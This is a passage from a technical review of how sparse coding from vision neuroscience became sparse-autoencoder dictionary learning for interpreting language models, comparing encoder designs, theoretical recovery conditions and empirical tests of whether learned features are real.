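$$v \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,v_1+\frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,v_2$$

where v₁ and v₂ are the vectors the two senses would have if they were separate words. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ones and trained vectors for them. With ten such pairs, the cosine similarity between the predicted and learned vectors was 0.91 for one common type of vector. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.) It fell to 0.77 when the merged words made up about 90 percent of the vocabulary.

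The equation alone does not determine the senses, because many sets of vectors could add up to the same total. Arora and colleagues therefore used K-SVD to learn roughly 2,000 patterns for the whole vocabulary, with at most five per word. The patterns for "tie" concerned clothing, sports seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and, mistakenly, opera singers. They chose the limit of five themselves, and noted that the last pattern or two for a word is often wrong. They cited Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper for sparse coding and named Faruqui's work as an inspiration.

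Olshausen co-wrote the next two papers. In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (2019), Zhang, Chen and colleagues learned 1,000 patterns from word vectors of 300 numbers each. They named the patterns after the words in whose vectors they were strongest, but could not identify a meaning for just under 10 percent. When they added four times the "female" pattern to the vector for "king", the nearest word was "queen". In vectors trained on a broad crawl of the web, "king" also contained a "bedding" pattern, presumably because of king-size beds. That pattern was missing from "king" in vectors trained only on Wikipedia.

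In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues moved from fixed word vectors to BERT, a 12-layer language model. BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and it revises each word's vector from layer to layer according to context. Yun and colleagues learned a single dictionary for all the layers.

One pattern responded to every sense of "left" at the input but almost only to the sense "departed" by the fourth layer. A simple classifier that used only this pattern's coefficient could tell the verb from other uses of "left" about as well as a version of BERT trained for the task, with scores of 96.5 and 96.3 out of 100. Another pattern responded to runs of adjectives. Its coefficient was 9.5 for a sentence from a music review, 9.2 after the researchers substituted other adjectives, 6.2 with neutral adjectives and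 0 for an unrelated sentence. This comparison is better evidence than a list of top examples because it also includes text to which the pattern should not respond.

Zhang and colleagues cited Olshausen and Field's papers of 1996 and 1997. Yun and colleagues, who included Olshausen and LeCun, cited neither, so someone tracing only citations would miss one of the most direct links in this history. Neither group cited Barlow's work or Field's work of 1987 and 1994, and the algorithm passed from vision to language without the argument about what a sensory system is for.

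### The superposition argument

Interpretability researchers had a problem that seemed to call for such an algorithm. They wanted to explain a network through its neurons, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

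One possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Arora and colleagues had already described word senses as lying in "linear superposition". In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, studied the idea in toy networks. One network had to compress five features into two neurons and then reconstruct them. When the features were often active, the network kept only two. When each was absent about 90 percent of the time, it kept all five, in directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Overlapping directions cause errors mainly when several features are active at once, which rarely happens when features are sparse.

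Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, gives conditions for recovering the features. Suppose every direction has length 1 and no two overlap by more than μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between them. Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that basis pursuit recovers any combination of k features exactly if

$$k<\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

With μ = 0.1, this guarantees recovery of up to five active features. The guarantee covers the worst case, and typical cases are much easier. For n random directions with k active at a time, about 2k ln(n/k) dimensions are usually enough, so a layer with about 120 dimensions could hold 4,096 features with ten active at a time.

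But these results assume that the directions are known. An interpretability researcher has to learn the directions and the coefficients together, which requires several premises:

- Each feature has a fixed direction, and the activations are roughly a weighted sum of these directions.
- There are more features than neurons.
- Few features are active for any one input.
- The directions do not overlap too much.

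The first premise is in dispute because some concepts may each need several dimensions. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a dictionary can satisfy the other three premises without its elements matching any concept a person would recognise.

The third premise matters most for the comparison with Field. He could measure the sparseness of natural scenes because he had the pixels and could try different codes on them. His test could have gone against Gabor filters, as it did for his pictures of dots and gratings. Nobody can observe a network's features before choosing a method to find them. Bricken and colleagues therefore relied on reasonable but indirect support, namely a "long-standing hypothesis" that many hidden variables in the world are sparse and the few features that researchers already understood.

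If the premise is false, the method can give a plausible but wrong answer. For example, if a network's features have the same directions as the three dictionary elements, and the first two are both active at strength 2, a method with an L1 penalty will select only the diagonal feature, as it did for the image (2, 2).

The sparse code is also in a different place. Field thought V1 itself had many units, with only a few active at a time. Under superposition, the network's own neurons carry something closer to a compact code, and the sparse code appears only in the dictionary a researcher fits to them.

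A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition either. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron in a model that must predict one of four equally common outcomes, A to D, each indicated by its own feature. If the neuron fires only for A, it identifies the outcome a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves three possibilities. The model's average loss, a measure of prediction error, is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, it always leaves two possibilities, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. When Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic, so making a network's own activity sparse was not enough to make it interpretable.

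### Sparse autoencoders for language models

Autoencoders had already been used on word vectors. Zhang and colleagues mention 2018 work by Anant Subramanian and others, who trained an autoencoder that kept only a fixed number of units active.

In late 2022, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at the AI company Conjecture took up the problem of superposition in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Like Olshausen and Field in 1996, they began with artificial data with known components. The data contained twice as many features as dimensions. Only a few features were active at a time, some were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

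Sharkey and colleagues found that, on artificial data, an autoencoder recovered almost all of the true features over a nearly tenfold range of L1 penalties, and still did so with a dictionary up to eight times too large. When the penalty was too weak, the autoencoder rebuilt the data well without finding the true features, as they had thought it might. Results from a small language model looked different from those on the artificial data, and they could not tell whether they had found real features.

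They named sparse coding as the source of the method, citing Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper and Chen and Donoho's work on basis pursuit. These citations are clear evidence that both vision science and signal processing influenced the method.

A group that included Sharkey then applied the method to a language model with 70 million parameters. They released the results in 2023 and published them in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). An automated test measured how well a short description predicts a unit's activity, and their features scored higher on average than neurons, principal components or independent components. For dictionary learning, they cited Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper and Lee's 2006 algorithms.

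Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations from a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons. The autoencoders had dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and the team studied one with 4,096 in detail. They had first tried several standard methods of dictionary learning, but preferred the autoencoder because it could handle so much data and because a more powerful method might find features that the network itself could not use.

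Some features were more specific than the researchers had expected. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while the dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to those that encoded ordinary text.

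They also trained a second language model from a different random start. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The features are therefore not accidents of one training run, but both models learned from the same data, so the features they share could reflect the text as much as how the networks work.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held this feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Interventions like this show that a direction affects what the model does, which the early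 word-vector studies could not, but they do not establish that the model's computation is made up of such features.

By this stage, dictionary learning was a general tool. Bricken and colleagues call their decomposition mathematically identical to dictionary learning and describe their encoder as an approximation to sparse coding. The method descends from work on vision, but Barlow and Field wanted to explain why a brain would use a sparse code, while Bricken and colleagues wanted a code that people could read.

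### Sparse autoencoders and brain recordings

Neuroscientists have also begun to use sparse autoencoders, though the two studies here trained them on artificial networks, not directly on recordings. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) used a transformer that predicts, from calcium imaging of a mouse's visual cortex, what the mouse is seeing. They expanded 64 of the transformer's internal values into 192 autoencoder units and kept only the most active units for each input.

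The transformer identified the direction of a moving grating, and the rate at which its stripes passed, about 45 percent of the time. With the autoencoder in place, accuracy was still above 40 percent. Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time for direction and 20 percent for rate. The median autoencoder unit responded to 40 percent of the combinations of direction and rate, compared with 90 percent for the median original unit. The autoencoder thus made the transformer easier to interpret with a small loss of accuracy. This does not show that the mouse's neurons use a sparse code, because the limit on active units applied only to the autoencoder.

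Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, trained autoencoders on several image-recognition networks. They compared the autoencoders' units with functional magnetic resonance imaging of eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs. For each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, they looked for the unit that responded most similarly to the same photographs. Units that matched voxels in a face-selective area responded to faces, and those that matched voxels in a word-selective area responded to words.

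The highest cosine similarity for any voxel was 0.76, but the average best match was only 0.24. Models trained specifically to predict the voxels averaged 0.34. So the match is real but modest for most of the visual cortex. Each voxel also combines the activity of many neurons, so even a close match would not show how sparsely those neurons respond.

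## How does a sparse autoencoder differ from the original method?

Like Olshausen and Field's 1996 model, a sparse autoencoder describes its data as a weighted sum of a few dictionary elements, and its training loss is nearly the same. It differs mainly in how it finds the coefficients. The 1996 algorithm searched for the best coefficients for each image, whereas an autoencoder computes them in one pass through a trained encoder. This makes it fast enough for billions of activations, but for some inputs no encoder of the usual kind can find coefficients as good as the search finds.

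### The two methods side by side

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, write the autoencoder as an encoder followed by a decoder. With ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, these are

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\,a+b_d$$

Here x is an activation vector, the matrices W contain weights, and the vectors b are constant offsets called biases. Training lowers the average of the first expression below. The second is the 1996 cost function in the same notation.

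$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |a_i| \qquad\qquad E = \tfrac{1}{2}\|I-\hat{I}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

| Olshausen and Field, 1996 | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Image patch I | Activation vector x |
| Dictionary element φᵢ | Column i of the decoder matrix |
| Coefficient found by settling | Coefficient from one forward pass |
| Penalty S, with a choice of three shapes | Usually L1, or a limit on the number of active units |
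| Rescaling of elements to equalise the variance of the coefficients | Often a fixed length of 1 for each column |
| Whitened input | Usually unwhitened input |
| No counterpart | Encoder weights and biases |

Under plain gradient descent, the decoder learns by essentially the same rule as the 1996 dictionary. But the coefficients come from the encoder, so the encoder's mistakes also affect what the decoder learns.

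Both losses treat each input separately. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) that this implicitly assumes neighbouring parts of an image have unrelated codes. When they changed the loss to link neighbouring patches, autoencoders recovered known features better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings.

### Non-negative coefficients

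In the 1996 model, a coefficient of −2 for an edge element describes the same edge with light and dark reversed. ReLU rules out negative coefficients, so a standard sparse autoencoder needs two columns to represent both versions of the edge. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that doubling the number of columns is enough to turn any signed code into a non-negative one.

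In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) argue that non-negative coefficients waste space on pairs such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". They built an autoencoder with signed coefficients and tested it at three places in each of two language models. With half as many units, it reconstructed the activations about as well as a non-negative autoencoder. But in a blinded check, the two directions of a unit rarely had meanings that a reader could name as opposites, so the signed units saved space mostly by packing unrelated features together.

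### One pass instead of a search

Computing coefficients with a trained encoder is called amortised inference, because the computation used to train the encoder is spread over all later inputs. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a trained encoder processes about 1.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while a step-by-step search processes 13,000 on the same kind of graphics card.

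A standard search method, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), shows what the encoder leaves out. For non-negative coefficients, and ignoring the decoder's bias, it repeats the step

$$a \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\left(a+\eta\left[W_d^\top(x-W_d\,a)-\lambda\right]\right)$$

where η is a step size. If all the coefficients start at zero, the first step is

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(\eta\,W_d^\top x-\eta\lambda)$$

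The algorithm's first step has the same form as the autoencoder's encoder. Overlaps between elements affect the result only from the second step on, when the algorithm subtracts what the active elements already explain.

The earlier dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 shows the effect. With λ = 0.5, sparse coding gives these coefficients:

| Input | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Diagonal |
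|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 2.33 |

The diagonal element has the same dot product, 2.83, with all three inputs, so its coefficient after one ISTA step is the same for each. For (2, 2), with η = 0.5, the first step sets the diagonal coefficient to 1.16 and the other two to 0.75. Later steps raise the diagonal coefficient and lower the other two, which reach zero at the 22nd step.

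Training the encoder's weights separately from the dictionary does not solve the problem. Suppose the diagonal unit applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the inputs, with any weights w. The input (2, 2) is the midpoint of the other two, so

$$w\cdot(2,2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w\cdot(4,0)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,w\cdot(0,4)$$

If the unit is silent for (4, 0) and (0, 4), both sums on the right are at or below its threshold. Their average is too, so the unit must also be silent for (2, 2). No such encoder can match sparse coding on all three inputs. If the diagonal unit stays silent, the other two have to represent (2, 2), which gives a loss of 1.75 instead of 1.29. The amortisation gap is the difference between the loss of the encoder's code and that of the best code.

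O'Neill and colleagues proved more generally that an encoder with one weighted sum per feature cannot recover every combination of N features that share M dimensions, if M is smaller than N and two or more features can be active at once. To recover every combination, the encoder would have to output the same correct strength for feature 1 whether or not feature 2 is active. Feature 2 would therefore have to add nothing to the weighted sum for feature 1, and the same holds for every pair. But N weighted sums without interference require N independent dimensions, and the input has only M.

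The proof concerns exact recovery of every possible combination. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge earlier work showing that a one-pass encoder can succeed with high probability on typical inputs if its weights start close enough to the true dictionary. The theorem therefore shows that a gap exists, but not that it is large in practice.

### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty shrinks every active coefficient. Robert Tibshirani described this effect in statistics in 1996, and Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey identified it in sparse autoencoders in 2024. Several newer designs avoid this shrinkage by selecting which units are active without penalising the size of their activations.

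TopK keeps the k largest encoder outputs for each input and sets the rest to zero. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed it in 2013, and Leo Gao and colleagues later used it to train an autoencoder with 16 million units on activations from GPT-4. With k = 1 and the dictionary elements as encoder weights, it selects the right element for all three inputs in the example:

| Input | Match with (1, 0) | Match with (0, 1) | Match with diagonal | Selected |
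|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 2.83 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 2.83 | (0, 1) |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | Diagonal |

The midpoint argument does not apply to TopK because the units compete. The diagonal's match is always 2.83, but whether TopK selects it depends on the other units' matches. The competition is crude, however, because TopK picks all k units at once and ignores their overlap. With k = 2 and the same weights, it would represent (2, 2) with the diagonal at 2.83 and one of the other elements at 2, so the reconstruction would be (4, 2) or (2, 4).

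JumpReLU, which Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each unit its own learned threshold θ:

$$a_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i>\theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here zᵢ is the unit's weighted sum plus its bias. Training penalises the number of active units, L0, instead of their total activity. The units do not compete, so the midpoint argument applies to JumpReLU as it does to ReLU.

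Each design assumes something different about the features. Under the Bayesian interpretation, L1 assumes that strong activations are rarer than weak ones. TopK assumes that every input contains the same number of features, so it fixes population sparseness exactly. It does not fix lifetime sparseness, so some units may never be active. JumpReLU lets the number of features vary but assumes that a fixed threshold can distinguish a feature that is present from interference by other features. BatchTopK is a compromise that fixes only the average number of active units during training and uses a fixed threshold afterward.

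Rehn and Sommer had also switched from L1 to L0 in their model of V1, and JumpReLU has the same form as their rule for a single element. But they could check their model against the receptive fields of recorded cells. Researchers who train autoencoders on language models have no recordings of the true features, so their main evidence for the switch is that the autoencoders reconstruct activations better with the same number of active units.

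### How large is the gap?

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three features active at a time. Their score was the average correlation between the true features and the learned ones, where 1 is perfect. They compared the standard encoder with sparse coding and with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an encoder with an extra layer of units.

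- When the true coefficients were available for training, the best MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder.
- When only the true dictionary was available, MLPs scored nearly 10 percent higher, and optimising the coefficients separately for each input did best.
- When the methods had to learn everything, sparse coding scored over 10 percent higher on the coefficients, and both it and the MLPs scored about 10 percent higher on the dictionary.

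Recovering three active features out of 16 takes about 10 dimensions by the rule of thumb in the previous section, so even an ideal method might sometimes fail with 8. A larger test, with 20 of 1,000 features active, had 200 dimensions, well above what the rule requires, and the MLPs' lead over the standard encoder was slightly bigger. Some of sparse coding's lead may come from negative feature strengths, which a ReLU encoder cannot output. The paper describes drawing feature strengths from a normal distribution, which would make half of them negative.

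The results were less favourable to sparse coding on a real language model, GPT-2 Small. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on 406 million tokens, with 16,896 dictionary elements for activations of 768 numbers. One method was a version of the locally competitive algorithm described earlier, with 100 steps of inference per batch. They measured interpretability by having one language model describe each feature from examples and another use the description to predict where the feature would be active.

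| | Standard encoder | MLP | Locally competitive algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Active units per input | 35.7 | 31.1 | 18.6 |
| Units never active | 11% | 22% | 0% |
| Median interpretability score (F1, maximum 1) | About 0.6 | 0.83 | About 0.6 |

The MLP's features were the easiest to describe, although the MLP is also an amortised encoder. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the locally competitive algorithm's weak result to poor tuning, and they could not explain why the MLP did so well.

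A better search does not make up for a bad dictionary. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial data in which certain features never occurred together, then tested them on the missing combinations, where they did badly. A search with the true dictionary recovered the features almost perfectly, but the same search with the autoencoder's dictionary still did worse, because many of its elements pointed in the wrong directions. Classical dictionary learning found better elements in small problems but failed in large ones.

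*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It closed most of the gap by applying orthogonal matching pursuit, a search method that recalculates all the chosen coefficients each time it adds an element, to a trained dictionary. But it measured how well a language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured whether the method found the true features, which a search can miss while still rebuilding an activation accurately from the wrong elements.

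### Encoders with several steps

In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed a compromise between a full search and a single pass. LISTA, their learned version of ISTA, runs a small, fixed number of steps and trains the weights in each step to approximate the full search's result. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* describes the sparse autoencoder as a special case of LISTA with the fewest steps. In a related approach, *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) uses a learned encoder to make a first guess and then refines it.

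Work on autoencoders has recently returned to LISTA. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) told the AI model Claude to improve autoencoders on an artificial benchmark. Claude found Gregor and LeCun's paper and adapted its method. Together with several other changes, this raised the score for detecting features from 0.88 to 0.97, matching classifiers trained on the true answers. Using more than three steps improved the reconstruction but made the features worse. Results on language models have been mixed so far.

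Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) turned matching pursuit into an encoder. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* notes that one-pass recovery is guaranteed only when dictionary elements overlap little. For (2, 2), their encoder would pick the diagonal first and leave no remainder, so it avoids TopK's error with k = 2. On images of handwritten digits, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of one-pass encoders levelled off. Its dictionary elements overlapped more than those of the one-pass encoders, but the elements it chose for any one image overlapped less.

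A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), tested the encoder on 20 artificial features, some of which were special cases of others. Standard autoencoders tilted the specific elements towards the general ones. The matching-pursuit encoder kept the two levels apart and preserved the relations within each level, as long as the features did not overlap too much. It also reconstructed the activations of four image models better with the same number of active units.

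These advantages did not carry over when Chanin (2025) tried the method on a language model, Gemma-2-2B, in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*. Reconstruction was again better, but individual units were worse at detecting known concepts. More of the general units also failed to respond when a more specific unit was active, a problem called feature absorption. Training took about 24 hours, versus about 2 for a standard autoencoder. Chanin suspects that the more flexible encoder lowers the error in ways that have little to do with the model's features. Bricken and colleagues had preferred a simple encoder partly because of a similar worry.

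Matching pursuit can also make training faster if the dictionary is not learned by gradient descent. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* builds a dictionary from actual activations, adding one whenever the existing elements reconstruct it poorly. This takes about 1 percent of the time needed to train an autoencoder.

### Whitening the activations

Olshausen and Field whitened their photographs before training, but most work on sparse autoencoders skips this step. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, restored it. They computed the principal components of a language model's activations, scaled each one to equal variance, and gave the result to the encoder. Averages over two models and several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels were:

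| | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Accuracy of the best single unit at detecting a concept | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removal of a misleading association | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Selective removal of one concept | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening made single units better detectors in both designs but made reconstruction slightly worse. The last two rows show the effect of switching off selected units. In these rows, the ReLU autoencoder's scores rose by a large percentage (372 percent in the last row) from a low base, and even with whitening they remained below those of the unwhitened TopK autoencoder. The changes for TopK in these rows are not statistically significant.

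Sarawatula and Klindt converted the reconstruction back to the original scale before measuring the error, whereas Olshausen and Field measured it on the whitened images in 1996. Unlike the 1996 method, Sarawatula and Klindt's had no filter for the finest detail, and they suspect that their autoencoders use some of their capacity on noisy directions.

### Sparse coding without an encoder

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) drops the encoder and goes back to a search for each input. Olshausen and David Klindt are co-authors, and Klindt also co-wrote the papers by O'Neill, Barin-Pacela and Sarawatula.

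Vafaii and colleagues first extended the argument against one-pass encoders to probabilities. For example, a wet lawn could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the sprinkler never wets the roof. They proved that when two elements overlap in this way, no function of a single weighted sum can give the exact probability that a feature is present. The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, but not TopK.

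In their model, called BeFOND, each feature is either present or absent, and unit i holds a probability rᵢ that it is present. The probability is an S-shaped function of an internal state uᵢ. If the elements have length 1 and the noise has a variance of 1, their inference rule simplifies to

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = b_i-\tfrac{1}{2}-\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}\,r_j-\beta\,(u_i-u_{0,i})$$

As in the earlier equations, bᵢ is the match between the input and element i, and Cᵢⱼ is the overlap between two elements. The last term pulls the state back towards a resting value u₀,ᵢ with strength β, and this resting value reflects how common the feature is. The rule closely resembles the locally competitive algorithm of 2008, but uses probabilities instead of coefficients.

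The larger change is in how the dictionary learns. Under ordinary gradient descent, an element learns only from inputs that activate it, so a feature present in one input out of 10,000 learns about 100 times more slowly than one present in one out of 100. A natural gradient measures the size of a step by the change in the model's probabilities rather than in its parameters. Vafaii and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, this lets all elements learn at the same rate, however rare their features are.

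They compared BeFOND with several autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of 524,288 elements. The intervention test checks whether changing selected units changes one attribute of something, such as a city's country, without affecting its other attributes.

| | Training tokens | Concept detection, best single unit | Intervention test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
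| Best one-pass autoencoder on each test | 50 million | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Another search-based model, with ordinary learning | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

BeFOND matched Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders, at concept detection after training on only about 6 million tokens. Part of this efficiency could come from whitening, which Vafaii and colleagues applied to the activations for every model except Gemma Scope. BeFOND also needs more computation per token because its inference takes repeated steps. Its lead in concept detection is small, and the differences between methods shrink when a classifier can use five units instead of one.

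The model in the last row of the table also ran a search for each input, but it did worse than the one-pass autoencoders. This suggests that replacing the encoder with a search is not enough. The model differed from BeFOND in more than its learning rule, so comparing the two does not isolate the cause. Still, the result fits Barin-Pacela and colleagues' finding that the dictionary is the harder part of the problem.

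## Are the features that sparse autoencoders find real?

Nobody has a list of the features inside a language model, so researchers can judge an autoencoder's features only by what they can test. Four tests recur:

- **Recovery:** when the data come from known features, the autoencoder finds those features.
- **Stability:** a second autoencoder trained on the same activations finds the same features.
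- **Use by the network:** changing a feature changes the network's behaviour in the way its description predicts.
- **Usefulness:** people can do something with the features that they could not do as well without them.

### When do the data determine the dictionary?

Recovery is possible only if the data have a single best sparse description. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved conditions that guarantee this. They assume that every data point is an exact weighted sum of at most k elements from a dictionary of m elements. The main condition is that two different sets of coefficients, each with at most k nonzero entries, never produce the same data point. If this holds and the sample is large and varied enough, any dictionary of m elements that reproduces the data just as sparsely matches the original, except possibly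 in the order, length and sign of its elements.

The proof is short when k is 1, and one data point per element is enough. A rival dictionary must reproduce each point with a single element, so each original element is a multiple of some rival element. Two original elements cannot be multiples of the same rival element, because they would then be multiples of each other, which the condition rules out. The two dictionaries therefore match one to one.

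The dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal meets the condition for k = 1, because no two of its elements are parallel. It fails for k = 2, because the image (2, 2) could then come from either the first two elements together or the diagonal alone.

For coefficients of random strength, a sufficient number of data points is

$$(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$$

which means k + 1 examples of every possible combination of k elements. For 16 features with three active at a time, this is 2,240. For 4,096 features with ten active, it is about 4 × 10³⁰, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion sets of activations. Fewer may well be enough, but the theorem does not promise it. The theorem also assumes exact reconstruction and the right values of k and m. Someone training an autoencoder on a language model has to guess both numbers, and the reconstruction always has some error.

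Hillar and Sommer describe an encouraging case with photographs. Random mixing compressed patches of 16 by 16 pixels to half as many numbers, and sparse coding of the compressed patches gave a dictionary that looked like noise. But correlating the coefficients with the original patches recovered Gabor functions, so the sparse code had survived the compression.

These results assume that features are fixed directions. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) asked when a trained network would represent them that way. They considered a classifier whose correct labels depend on hidden variables through n′ independent weighted sums. If the network's layer has at least n′ neurons, then at the training optimum the part of its activity that affects the output is linear in the hidden variables. With fewer neurons, the best representation is generally non-linear, so the variables have no fixed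 directions. In a test with n′ = 8, a non-linear encoder did better than a linear one in layers of two to six neurons, and both were nearly perfect in layers of eight or more.

The linear case can still have more hidden variables than neurons. If the variables are sparse and the weighted sums meet Hillar and Sommer's condition, a sparse method can recover each variable separately. It is unclear whether language models fall into the linear case. They choose among tens of thousands of tokens or more using a few thousand dimensions, so they may have fewer neurons than that case requires.

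### Tests with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders could recover known features from artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and combined about 20 at a time to make each activation. They then trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders, the last of which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. They gave each of the four designs the correct dictionary size and average number of active units.

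When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 70 percent of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any element that BatchTopK learned.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one in 16 inputs and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. Such incomplete dictionaries can reconstruct so much partly because the most common 8 percent of features account for more than half of all activations in this set-up, and the most common 43 percent account for almost 99 percent.

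The test is hard because it has only 100 dimensions. By the rule of thumb given earlier, recovering 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 200, even when the directions are known. But TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, which shows that the directions could be learned. The artificial features also occurred independently, unlike most real ones. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions.

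### Autoencoders that are partly random

For a real network, Korznikov and colleagues replaced the missing answer key with a control. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 units on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, and kept part of some of them random:

- With a **frozen dictionary**, the elements keep their random starting directions and only the encoder learns.
- With a **soft-frozen dictionary**, the elements can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions.
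- With a **frozen encoder**, each unit responds to a random pattern, and only the thresholds and the dictionary learn.

If the usual scores measure whether an autoencoder has found real features, full training should win easily. For the BatchTopK design with 160 active units, the results were:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen dictionary | Frozen dictionary | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
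| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Concept detection, best single unit | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Concept detection, best five units | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Editing one attribute only | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The last row concerns whether the network uses the features, and it comes from the same kind of test as the intervention scores in the previous section. The soft-frozen autoencoder did as well as the trained one on this test. It was also nearly as interpretable, scoring about 0.87 against 0.90. The interpretability score again measures how well a language model predicts a unit's activity from a description, and guessing would score 0.5.

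However, Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that an element of the soft-frozen dictionary has practically no chance of pointing straight at a given feature, but the element can still learn a lot about that feature. It can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space used here typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.95 with the starting direction, which still allows up to 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, lowered the editing score only to 0.681.

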